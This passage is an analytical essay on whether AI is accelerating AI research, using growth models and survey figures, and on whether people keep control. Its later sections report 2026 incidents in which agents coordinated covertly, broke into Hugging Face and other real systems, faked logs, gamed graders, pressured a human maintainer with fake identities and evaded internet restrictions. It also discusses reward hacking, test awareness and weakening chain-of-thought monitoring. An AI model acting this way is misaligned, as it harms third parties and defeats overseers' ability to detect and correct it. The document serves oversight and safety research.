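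The other clue comes from OpenAI, which asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If losing 40% of the people is as bad as losing the agents, the agents multiply labour by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. If losing 30% of the compute is equally bad, α is about 0.41. The researchers were guessing about a hypothetical trade, but both clues put α well below 0.72.

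The weak point of this argument is its assumption that useful AI labour grows only in proportion to efficiency. Better software makes AI systems that do research smarter as well as cheaper to run, and one smarter researcher may be worth many mediocre ones. With α = 0.41, growth would still accelerate if each doubling of efficiency raised useful AI labour more than 3.4-fold. Whether growth accelerates therefore depends largely on how much more research a better model can do.

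A loop too weak to accelerate on its own can still make progress permanently faster, because companies keep buying chips. Suppose staff and compute used to grow at the same steady rate, and compute continues to do so after AI takes over the research. With α = ½ and the other values above, efficiency would eventually grow about 3.3 times as fast as before, a factor of β/(β − αλ), and then stay at that rate. METR's finding that the overall pace has doubled implies that efficiency is growing about three times as fast. Research at Anthropic is far from fully automated, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, the doubling could last for years without the loop ever accelerating on its own.

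*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. Progress can be rapid without amplifying itself, and a system can begin to amplify itself before anyone notices an acceleration. In the equation above, doubling *a* doubles the pace but does not affect whether αλ exceeds β. The paper adds that when companies share improvements, the industry can become self-amplifying even if no single company is.

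Even a speed-up that fed on itself would have to end eventually. A model from Forethought, a research organisation, therefore accounts for how much more efficient software can become before it reaches its limit. That determines how far the speed-up would go once it had begun.

### Cotra's calculation

The day after METR published its assessment, Cotra (2026), a METR staff member who had not worked on it or seen the unredacted version, calculated how much AI must be helping the researchers themselves. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* starts from the doubled overall pace and works backwards in three steps.

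Cotra first converts the speed-up in overall progress into a speed-up in algorithmic efficiency. If training compute grows no faster than before, doubling the overall pace requires efficiency to grow 1 + 1/*s* times as fast, where *s* is the share of progress that came from efficiency before the speed-up. That is 3 times as fast if the share was half, and 2.5 times if it was two thirds. She gives a range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to between 2 and 3 because the speed-up may be smaller than METR thinks or AI may have caused only part of it.

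The second step goes from efficiency to labour. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute are about equally important, which in the equation means α = ½ and λ = 1. Research input is then the square root of the product of labour and compute. With compute unchanged, labour has to be multiplied by the square of the desired speed-up, so the uplift is between 4 and 9.

The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Cotra roughly estimates the necessary uplift at perhaps tenfold. The growth model gives a similar number if efficiency tripled every year before the speed-up and β = 1. After four months at twice the old pace, efficiency is 1.44 times as high as it would otherwise have been, so ideas are 1.44 times as hard to find. Compensating for that takes 1.44², or about 2.1, times as much labour, which raises the fourfold uplift to 8.3.

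The uplift required to hold the doubled pace is 12 after six months and 36 after a year, which means AI's help would have to triple every six months. At three times the old pace, the required uplift would already be 39 after four months, so "about ten" corresponds to the lower end of Cotra's range.

The squaring step contributes most to the result, and it depends entirely on the combined weight of labour, αλ.

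| αλ | Labour uplift if efficiency grows twice as fast | Labour uplift if efficiency grows three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 8 | 27 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |

Cotra notes that tenfold is surprisingly close to the 12-fold gain Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls. Earlier estimates were much lower. After Anthropic's April survey, the AI Futures Project wrote that Kokotajlo's median estimate of the coding speed-up was twofold, and that Greenblatt privately put the uplift for all AI research labour at 1.7-fold. The OpenAI survey also implies about 1.7-fold. If Cotra's figure is right, either help from AI grew several-fold within months or Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI. Both are possible, since Anthropic staff were using models that nobody outside had. A smaller true speed-up, or a larger weight for labour, would also explain the gap.

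A tenfold uplift in Cotra's sense is also very demanding. She compares it to a time warp in which a researcher lives through ten days for each day outside, so thinking and reading become ten times as fast, as does typing. Giving each researcher nine assistants would not be equivalent. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold uplift is possible only if the tasks that AI doesn't speed up at all previously took at most 10% of a researcher's time.

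Cotra extrapolates from there that if researchers now do a year's work in a month, and better models shorten that time further, progress compounds. She writes in her subtitle that "if acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". She also calls the uplift estimate very uncertain and says a much higher or lower value is plausible.

The square root that makes today's uplift look so large also weakens the compounding. If αλ = ½ and β = 1, growth would slow down with a fixed supply of chips and labour that grows only in proportion to efficiency. Growth accelerates only if each doubling of efficiency raises useful labour more than fourfold. Something like this may have happened in 2026, when models went from being occasionally useful to being able to work alone for hours. For the extrapolation to hold, useful labour would have to keep rising that quickly,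 but that transition happens only once. The calculation is good evidence that researchers at Anthropic get much more help than "twice as fast" suggests, but weak evidence for superintelligence within a year.

### If chips and researchers can't replace each other

In the equation so far, enough labour can always make up for a shortage of compute. A thousand researchers who share the chips for one experiment may not get much further than ten. To allow for this, economists use the CES function from Kwa's calculation, with labour and compute as the two inputs. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and the two start with equal weights, research input is

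*R* = 2 / (1/*L* + 1/*K*).

If labour and compute both start at 1 and labour then grows without limit, the term 1/*L* approaches zero and *R* approaches 2. Adding researchers without adding chips can therefore at most double the pace of research.

| Labour, with compute fixed | Pace with elasticity 1 | Pace with elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| 4 times | 2 | 1.60 |
| 10 times | 3.2 | 1.82 |
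| 100 times | 10 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 2 |

METR's finding counts against this version. If efficiency at Anthropic is growing 2.5 to 3 times as fast as it used to, and its compute has only followed the old trend, the speed-up already exceeds the ceiling. A smaller speed-up barely fits. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, as Ord calculates, efficiency is growing about 1.8 times as fast. That requires a ninefold increase in labour, and even infinite labour would then add only another 11%.

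The observations rule out a ceiling this low, but not a higher one. With an elasticity of two thirds, unlimited labour would multiply the pace of research by 4, and with 0.8 by 16. A company facing a fourfold ceiling could easily reach 2.5, but would then find each further gain much harder. The observations are also consistent with a ceiling if λ is greater than 1. At 1.4, the lowest ceiling rises from 2 to 2.6.

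AI can also raise *K* without new chips by making experiments run faster, stopping failing runs early, or testing ideas on smaller models first. Such gains would let a company escape the ceiling for a while, but they are limited too. For example, if code already uses half of a chip's capacity, perfect code can at most double the chip's output.

Two of Cunningham's co-authors, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, tried in 2025 to estimate the elasticity from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. One difficulty is the question Chan and colleagues left open, whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. In 2024, according to an estimate in the same paper, OpenAI used 90% of its research compute for experiments and only 10% for final training runs.

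METR had much better data than that, and in the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, it reports no evidence of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months from data, algorithms, or compute for experiments and training. But METR's view of the bottlenecks "changed several times" as more detailed information arrived, and it isn't confident in its current one. Together with the speed-up itself, METR's finding is a good reason to doubt that chips will stop the acceleration during 2027, but it is little guide to what happens if the pace doubles again.

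Training compute could also hold back progress in another way. Cunningham and colleagues point to work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that algorithmic progress has mostly helped large training runs. In an extreme version, capability is min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. With *T* at 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising *A* from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until *T* also rises, so further gains from a burst of research would not arrive until the company had new data centres.

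### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists including two at METR, have made the most careful attempt to quantify the whole feedback loop. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if staff, compute and other outside inputs stopped growing, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. This is separate from automation, since a company could automate all its research and still see its progress slow if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough.

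The speed-up would feed on itself if three quantities multiply to more than 1. The first is how fast efficiency grows relative to research input. Both have roughly tripled every year, so this ratio is about 1. The second is how much capability rises with efficiency. On Epoch's index, a tenfold rise in effective compute has gone with a gain of about 15 points, or 6.5 points per unit of natural logarithm. The third is how much each extra point on the index adds to research effort. There is almost no direct evidence on this, but for the product to exceed 1, each point would have to add more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

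Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. If switching to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15% more productive, the speed-up would sustain itself.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close the companies are by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave researchers no clear benefit at the start of that period and made them four times as productive by the end, the figure Anthropic's staff estimated in the Mythos Preview survey. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. They conclude that the loop is probably not yet strong enough but is getting stronger.

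The fourfold estimate is probably too high, and it applies to people's work, not to research as a whole. If labour has half the weight, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles research effort, and the return falls to about 4% per point. The threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on how fast efficiency has been growing, and the estimates the paper lists differ widely.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
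|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (used in the paper) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The tenfold estimate covers every stage of building a model, while the threefold one covers only pretraining. If the tenfold estimate is right, a return of 9% is already above the threshold, but a return of 4% is not. The research input may have grown faster too, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The paper leaves out that growth because nobody has published how large the share is.

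These estimates are also averages over 2025 and early 2026, and the return is unlikely to be constant. Later reports from Anthropic suggest that it rose. If staff went from four times as productive to 12 times, the gain per point would have passed 15% as long as the newest internal models were less than about seven points above Mythos Preview. If labour has half the weight, that gap would have to be less than four points. Anthropic has published no scores for these models on Epoch's scale, and the polls are too rough for a calculation this sensitive.

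In a July 2026 note for METR, two of the co-authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. They consider the effect of better models on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link. The evidence to mid-2026 favours a loop that speeds up research without sustaining itself, though METR's later findings make that less certain. A confident conclusion either way would require data that only the companies have.

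The paper also explains how acceleration could begin and then stop. AI may be very good at improving some parts of model training and poor at others. Suppose two stages each account for half the cost of reaching a given capability, and AI makes one of them ten times as cheap. The total cost falls from 100 to 55, so efficiency rises 1.8-fold. Even if that stage became free, efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues think such episodes, which they call growth spurts, are likely. In its first months, a growth spurt would look much like an explosion from the inside.

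In a further loop, better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which make AI better still. This loop could continue even if software alone fell short of the threshold, but only as fast as people build factories and power stations. According to the paper, local opposition also led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Research judgment

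Counting labour as a single quantity assumes that AI can do every part of a researcher's job. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct test of this assumption, the two-paper experiment on which Salvaggio's doubts partly rest.

Most tests of AI research ask the agent to improve a numerical score. Some developers have instead sent AI-written papers to conferences for blind review, but acceptance depends heavily on chance. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the ones that get in. Kirgis and colleagues avoided these problems by giving agents the research questions from unpublished NeurIPS submissions and having each paper's authors grade the results. The agents could not look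 up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra credits for experiments and full web access. The agents managed the engineering, but the graders gave their papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents proposed directions close to those the human authors had taken, then dismissed them based on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and no review recommended acceptance. The reviewers raised many of the same problems that the human graders later did, but the agents responded by adding caveats rather than designing better experiments.

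The AI reviewers supplied criticism, but the agents lacked the skill to act on it by abandoning an approach. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness produced nearly all the same failures, so a faulty harness is unlikely to explain them.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written what they read, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Stronger models have come out since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them on more papers. The finding applies most clearly to mid-2026 agents that work alone for a week. It doesn't show how much the same agents help a researcher who tells them when to start again.

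Other evidence on judgment is more favourable to AI. Anthropic compared its researchers' choices during real projects with Claude's choices at the same points. Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview's choices were better 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. This result and the less favourable evidence can both be right, because picking the better next step is easier than noticing that a week's work is based on a bad idea.

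If people still have to supply the judgment in this loop, their time limits how much AI labour a company can use. Good judgment also saves compute. Suppose one experiment in ten leads to an improvement. A system that chose experiments well enough to raise that to two in ten would get twice as much from the same chips, equivalent to doubling *K*. AI systems with excellent judgment would therefore ease the compute bottleneck, while those in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment would mostly use the available compute on poorly chosen experiments.

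Forecasters disagree about how much more likely a speed-up would be if AI outperformed human researchers. In an August study by METR (2025), the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. METR then asked them to suppose that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, but the experts' rose only to 20.5%. The experts may have already expected AI to reach that level in most of the futures where progress sped up, or they may have thought something else would be the bottleneck.

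The loop might also work but improve only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that matter in the rest of the economy. The narrow capabilities could accelerate without the broad ones, especially where a computer can check the results. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* goes further, arguing that nobody can get good at solving problems without a supply of them, and that in many fields the only supply is slow, expensive work in the real world. On this view, an AI system confined to a data centre could become an excellent programmer without learning to run a hospital.

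This is a reasonable objection to the idea that automated research would quickly lead to mastery of everything, but it applies less to the dangers that come first. Software, mathematics, finding security flaws and much of AI research involve problems that are available inside the data centre. A speed-up limited to these fields would still leave less time to test each model. The gains could also spread to other fields, since a system built to do well on benchmarks might discover a way to learn new tasks from far fewer examples.

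### Measurements that would settle it

Companies hold much of the missing information in their records. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency inside the companies, the shares of research spending that go to staff, data, experiments and running AI agents, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. The first two would determine the return to research and roughly how much weight to give compute. Measuring efficiency at several scales of training would show whether better algorithms are useful only in larger training runs.

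The simplest test is whether a company's efficiency doubles in less and less time, by more than its growth in compute and staff explains. Outsiders could check this if the company published the date of each doubling along with its growth in compute and staff. They would need more than a few doublings, because a single lucky discovery can shorten one interval. METR saw historical data on efficiency at Anthropic, but because of the company's redactions, the public can't yet run this test for Anthropic, where it matters most.

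The elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is harder to observe. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment in which a company gives its teams random amounts of each. AI labour would be cheaper to vary than human labour. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But the rival theories predict almost the same result when only labour doubles. With twice the labour and the same compute, research goes 1.41 times as fast if the elasticity is 1 and 1.33 times as fast if it is 0.5, a difference too small for managers to judge. With ten times the labour, research goes 3.2 times as fast in the first case and 1.8 times in the second. A company could test this larger increase by giving some teams ten times as many agents for a few months while holding every team's compute for experiments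 fixed.

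## Whether people would keep control

Premise 4 of the case for alarm is that people can't count on controlling the systems that faster AI research produces, because the methods for aligning and overseeing them are not ready. Faster research would be much less worrying if people could count on that control. The premise no longer rests mainly on theory, because in 2026 AI agents broke into the computers of several real organisations.

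### How an agent comes to break its instructions

A model can act against its instructions without malice. One reason is that reinforcement learning rewards what a grader measures, which is never exactly what the developer wants. Suppose a grader checks whether a program passes its tests. Repairing the program earns full marks, but so does rewriting the tests, and training makes both more likely. Researchers call exploiting the grader in this way reward hacking.

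Developers can penalise the cheating they detect, but this works badly on impossible tasks. Suppose an honest success or an undetected cheat scores 1, an honest failure scores 0 and a detected cheat scores −1. If the grader detects a fraction *c* of cheats, cheating scores 1 − 2*c* on average. On a task that the model can honestly solve 60% of the time, cheating scores higher on average than honest work only if the grader detects fewer than 20% of cheats. On an impossible task, cheating scores higher if the grader detects fewer than 50%. Giving the model half a point for correctly reporting that a task is impossible would lower that threshold to 25%.

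A goal also gives an agent reasons to get past obstacles. Almost any task is easier with more information, wider access and no one interrupting. An agent that has learned to keep trying when its first approach fails may treat a security barrier like any other difficulty, unless it has learned the difference in training. Developers can't simply remove this persistence, because an agent that gives up easily is of little use.

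None of this requires an agent to have lasting aims. An agent that is only trying to raise its score on the current task might break into a computer to do so, but it would have no reason to do anything further once the task is over. An agent with aims beyond the task would have reasons to avoid shutdown, mislead people and wait for a better opportunity. This second kind is more dangerous because it could cause a failure that companies don't survive and so can't learn from.

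### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of the agents had discovered a way to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

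The agents that looked for help were usually stuck. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that the company's models had never solved. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on their message board. Some were impossible because the specified flaw could not give access to the hidden text.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the text without breaking in. But the published paper about the benchmark had led them to believe that a grader would read their transcripts and fail them for taking a shortcut. They therefore began working together to fool the grader, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. METR analyzed 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and found that 97 showed an interest in the grader, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and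 21 in helping their peers. OpenAI's grader never checked how an agent had obtained the text, so the agents could have submitted it on the first day and received full marks.

METR found that agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One justified carrying on with the words "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. METR's evidence contradicts a report by Fortune (2026), published in July before METR's inquiry, that the agents had not known they were hacking. It is broadly consistent with a Hugging Face employee's comment, quoted in the same report, that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

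A few agents refused to take part. Another proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but a second agent vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the first obeyed. No agent tried to warn a human. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six cases in which an agent considered doing so. Some of those agents thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no easy way to do it.

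The agents also did things that score-chasing does not explain well. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments whose results could help only the others. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated, but after other agents pressured it, it concluded "Sacrifice rational." Another agent paused because it recognised that it had no permission to harm a real company's systems, but it continued when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

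OpenAI thinks this cooperation came from training in which it let groups of agents work together. If so, the agents learned to cooperate without learning whose orders to distrust. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, worries that such communication could make it easier for AI systems to develop misaligned goals of their own. In July the group did adopt a goal that no person had given it, but that goal was limited to passing this one test. The agents sought credentials and control of computers in order to pass, and METR reports no plan that extended beyond the test.

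At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries. All the faked entries METR found were small trials. The agents' stated aim was to deceive the automated grader, and METR found only rare, weak signs that they were reasoning about how to hide from people.

That is reassuring, but the inquiry had limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. OpenAI set the period under study and could redact unpublished information, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what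 they noted. The number of agents and the course of events are well established, but it is much less certain that there was no serious plan to deceive people.

### How long it went unnoticed

OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents nine days after the break-in began. By then, according to its technical report, there had been warning signs for almost two months.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How people responded |
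|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One agent left a request for other agents in a shared system | No recorded response |
| Late May | Agents exchanged notes and reached the internet | An internal team noticed both |
| 27 June | Agents probed OpenAI's research network | An alert went off, but staff on call advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Heavy agent activity caused an outage | OpenAI closed the gaps it knew about, wiped the message board and resumed testing |
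| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board | No recorded response |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Agents continued to attack OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in |
| 19–20 July | Agents gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to investigate, and it found the link to Hugging Face a day later |

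The alert that led to the discovery was about the agents' activity inside OpenAI, not the attack on Hugging Face. The busiest phase of that attack ended early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis had identified as the main coordinators. No one had stopped them deliberately, and METR could not find out why they stopped.

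Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to notice and to act, and the dates support that. Staff had seen the message board in May and again in June, but the people leading the response in early July did not know what the board meant. OpenAI also received an alarm on 27 June and let the test continue, so a better alarm would not have been enough.

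### Other breaches in 2026

Companies other than OpenAI were also affected. Anadolu Agency reported in July that three Anthropic models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. The incidents dated back to April. In one, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported that Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September. Meta has also reported agents escaping from test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

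The UK AI Security Institute found similar behaviour when it tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Vested Finance's *OpenAI slows Astra as cyber capabilities raise a new AI safety alarm* reports that in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%), the models took unauthorised actions on the live internet that involved real people or organisations. Axios counts 19 such actions in all, most of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code.

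That case adds to the Hugging Face evidence because the agent tried to deceive a person, not just a grader. However, the 8% rate comes from cybersecurity tests, so it is weak evidence of how often an agent would do this while preparing a spreadsheet.

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) mentions that an experimental OpenAI model accessed a database of Australia's Medicare health system. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model* adds that the Australian government and the United Nations found OpenAI agents had used methods on their websites that resembled those in the Hugging Face attack but were less extensive. These brief accounts don't establish what the agents were trying to do or whether they did any damage. In September, after two months of repairs following the Hugging Face attack, another OpenAI agent still got around its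 internet restrictions and put questions to a public chatbot. The company then paused much of its work with its strongest models.

### A hundred agents at a mathematics conference

Google DeepMind accidentally produced a smaller version of the same problem in a setting that was much easier to study. Davide Paglieri and five colleagues created 100 agents from a single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and told them they were peers at a scientific conference and must not cheat. The agents had 71 mathematical problems to prove together, ranging from easy exercises to open questions. According to tbreak, they could post on a bulletin board, send private messages and read a shared library that automatically stored every proof the grader accepted.

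One agent found a flaw in the grader. The library stored that agent's fake proofs along with the real ones, so the other agents could see how to exploit the flaw too. Within 27 minutes the agents had "solved" every remaining problem. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that about a quarter of the agents audited proofs, boycotted the work or filed complaints in response. According to Renascence's *Deepmind put 100 AI agents in a room*, they failed because they had no way to enforce the rules.

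All 100 agents ran on the same model with nearly the same instructions, so they behaved differently largely because of what each one happened to see and do. A developer who tests one agent may therefore learn little about how a hundred behave together. A small minority of cheats ruined the whole set of problems.

The complaints are a hopeful sign, especially since no agent in the Hugging Face attack tried to alert a person. Agents may be more likely to report misconduct when they have an obvious way to do it, though the two experiments differed in too many other ways to be sure. A report is useful only if someone who can intervene reads it in time, and a supervisor who checked the complaints once an hour would probably have been too late.

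### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced in late September that it would not. The model was better than GPT-6 Astra at finishing complicated work but also more deceptive, in that it did not always report accurately what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model sometimes went beyond its task without asking and used outside tools even when this could be unsafe. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which OpenAI has not named publicly.

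Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had been trying to reduce "model laziness", the tendency to stop before a job is complete, and that it is hard to make an agent persist through difficulties without also making it overstep limits. This fits the account of persistence above, although OpenAI was still investigating the cause.

The episode supports both sides of the argument about control. OpenAI's tests found the problem, and the company gave up a commercially valuable release because of it. But OpenAI had presented GPT-6 Astra as its best-aligned model, and the next version was less well aligned. Alignment can deteriorate from one version to the next even when the developer is paying close attention.

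### Reading a model's reasoning

METR could reconstruct the agents' motives in July because the agents had written them down. People or other models can monitor a reasoning model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a task. OpenAI tries to avoid scoring models on this text during training, because a model that lost points for writing "I will cheat" might learn to leave out the sentence and cheat anyway. Perhaps because of this policy, the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not seem to disguise their reasoning, though they faked records of their actions.

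Monitoring is becoming harder, though. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI found the model's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's in adversarial tests. OpenAI also says that GPT-6 Astra is better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope, but harder monitoring could cancel out that improvement. For example, if violations fell from 1,000 to 500 while the share that monitors miss rose from 5% to 10%, 50 would still go unnoticed.

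The company's claim about scope also needs some caution. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulation, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. These results also reflect the models' skill, so they do not refute the claim, but they show that a model can appear safer in one set of tests and more dangerous in another.

Being able to follow a model's reasoning matters most after something has gone wrong. METR's investigators already found the agents' messages and reasoning difficult to interpret without a lot of context. If later models write less of their reasoning in a form people can follow, investigators may be able to tell that an agent broke into a system but not whether it wanted a higher score or something else.

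### When a model knows it is being tested

The ExploitGym agents knew which test they were taking, looked up its documentation and planned around an imagined grader. OpenAI calls this metagaming. Here it made the agents behave worse, because they would have had little reason to attack anyone if they had known how simple the real grader was.

A model that recognises a test could also behave better than it would in ordinary use, which is why Christiano puts less trust in good test results. Suppose a model would seriously break the rules in 1% of real tasks. If it can't tell tests from real work, 1,000 test runs will produce about ten violations, and the chance of seeing none is almost zero. If it recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those, the same number of runs will produce about one violation, and the chance of seeing none is 37%. The model could do this without a secret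 plan, just because it has learned that some situations are tests and that graders reward caution in them.

Developers can make tests more realistic, but a more capable model will usually be better at spotting the remaining differences. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence about a stronger model, unless developers have independent reason to think the model could not recognise the test.

### The case that control is holding

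Most of the serious incidents happened in unusual conditions. OpenAI and the UK institute were running cybersecurity tests in which agents were assigned to attack something. Anthropic had misconfigured the tests in which its models broke into real systems. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its public models from carrying out attacks, to measure the models' full capabilities. It also hadn't applied the monitoring it used for most of its internal coding agents.

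OpenAI has since measured how much these conditions mattered. A model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT. If 20,000 agents had run in July and 700 had joined the attack, a hundredfold reduction would have left seven. The number might have been lower still, since many agents joined only because others had. OpenAI also says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is weaker evidence, because the company had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour.

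Evidence from everyday use is also milder. Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that when Google analysed a million tasks by its coding agents, most of the incidents it flagged involved misunderstood instructions or excessive zeal. Google did not think truly dangerous autonomous agents existed yet. More capable models should misunderstand people less often, so such incidents could become rarer.

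Anthropic has rated the risk from Claude Opus 5.5 "low", which is reasonable because, as far as anyone knows, the model has neither the ability nor the inclination to escape control for long. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed little risk of catastrophe. But such a rating applies to one model at one time. If it depends partly on what the model can't yet do, it offers little reassurance about a more capable successor.

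The most encouraging result is that AI systems can do some alignment research themselves. In one trial, automated researchers mitigated all ten alignment failures they targeted. If this approach works more widely, the speed-up in AI research could also help safety work keep pace, which would weaken premise 4 considerably.

However, it has important limits. Someone must identify a failure and find a way to measure it before it can become a target. The most dangerous failures may be those that no one has noticed, or that appear only when a model is powerful enough to act on them. Mitigating a failure also doesn't necessarily eliminate it. An automated researcher rewarded for lowering a measured failure rate could learn to defeat the measurement, just as the ExploitGym agents tried to defeat their grader. People would have to check its fixes on problems it had not seen.

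The argument that the conditions were unusual also has a weakness. A company that misconfigures a test has lost control of it. The strongest models spend their first months inside the companies that build them, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions. A loss of control would also matter most inside those companies if AI increasingly does the research that produces its successors.

### What today's incidents show about stronger systems

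The incidents of 2026, which involved several models from at least two leading companies, show that current training does not reliably keep capable agents within their instructions. They also show that agents can work together without anyone planning it, and that a well-funded company can miss or misread this for weeks.

It is less clear whether stronger systems would do the same. To address the causes it found, OpenAI is changing its training to reward agents that stop when a task is broken and to make them distrust orders from other agents. But nobody outside the company has established how the behaviour arose in training or whether the new methods remove it. METR wants outside investigators to examine both questions after serious incidents, according to The Decoder. The changes may fix the behaviour in general, or only in situations like those in July.

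The incidents also aren't evidence either way about some of the worst possibilities. The agents in July did not need to seize lasting power to pass a test, so the fact that they didn't try doesn't show that they never would. METR did not study whether they would have done more harmful things in other circumstances. A future system might have better values than these agents did, or it might have worse values and be patient enough to hide them.

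A more capable agent understands better what people want, which should prevent many accidents. But when it does break the rules, it can do more and is harder to stop. The July agents were conspicuous. They overloaded a shared system, quarrelled over computers they had broken into, and triggered several alarms. A more capable group might make fewer such mistakes.

The number of AI agents alone would also make control harder. Chan and colleagues estimated that agents could supply 20 million researcher-days of work every day. If one in a million of those researcher-days led to a serious violation, there would be 20 violations a day. Most would probably have no lasting consequences, but people would need to catch the few that mattered, and do so faster than OpenAI did in July.

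Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot" in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence and added that it might be the last one people get. Her first claim is well supported, but her second is a guess, though one with a sound argument behind it. People know about the incidents of 2026 because someone eventually noticed them. If the number of reported incidents falls over the next few years, people won't be able to tell from the count alone whether AI systems have become safer or better at avoiding detection.

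## What AI companies can do to keep people in charge

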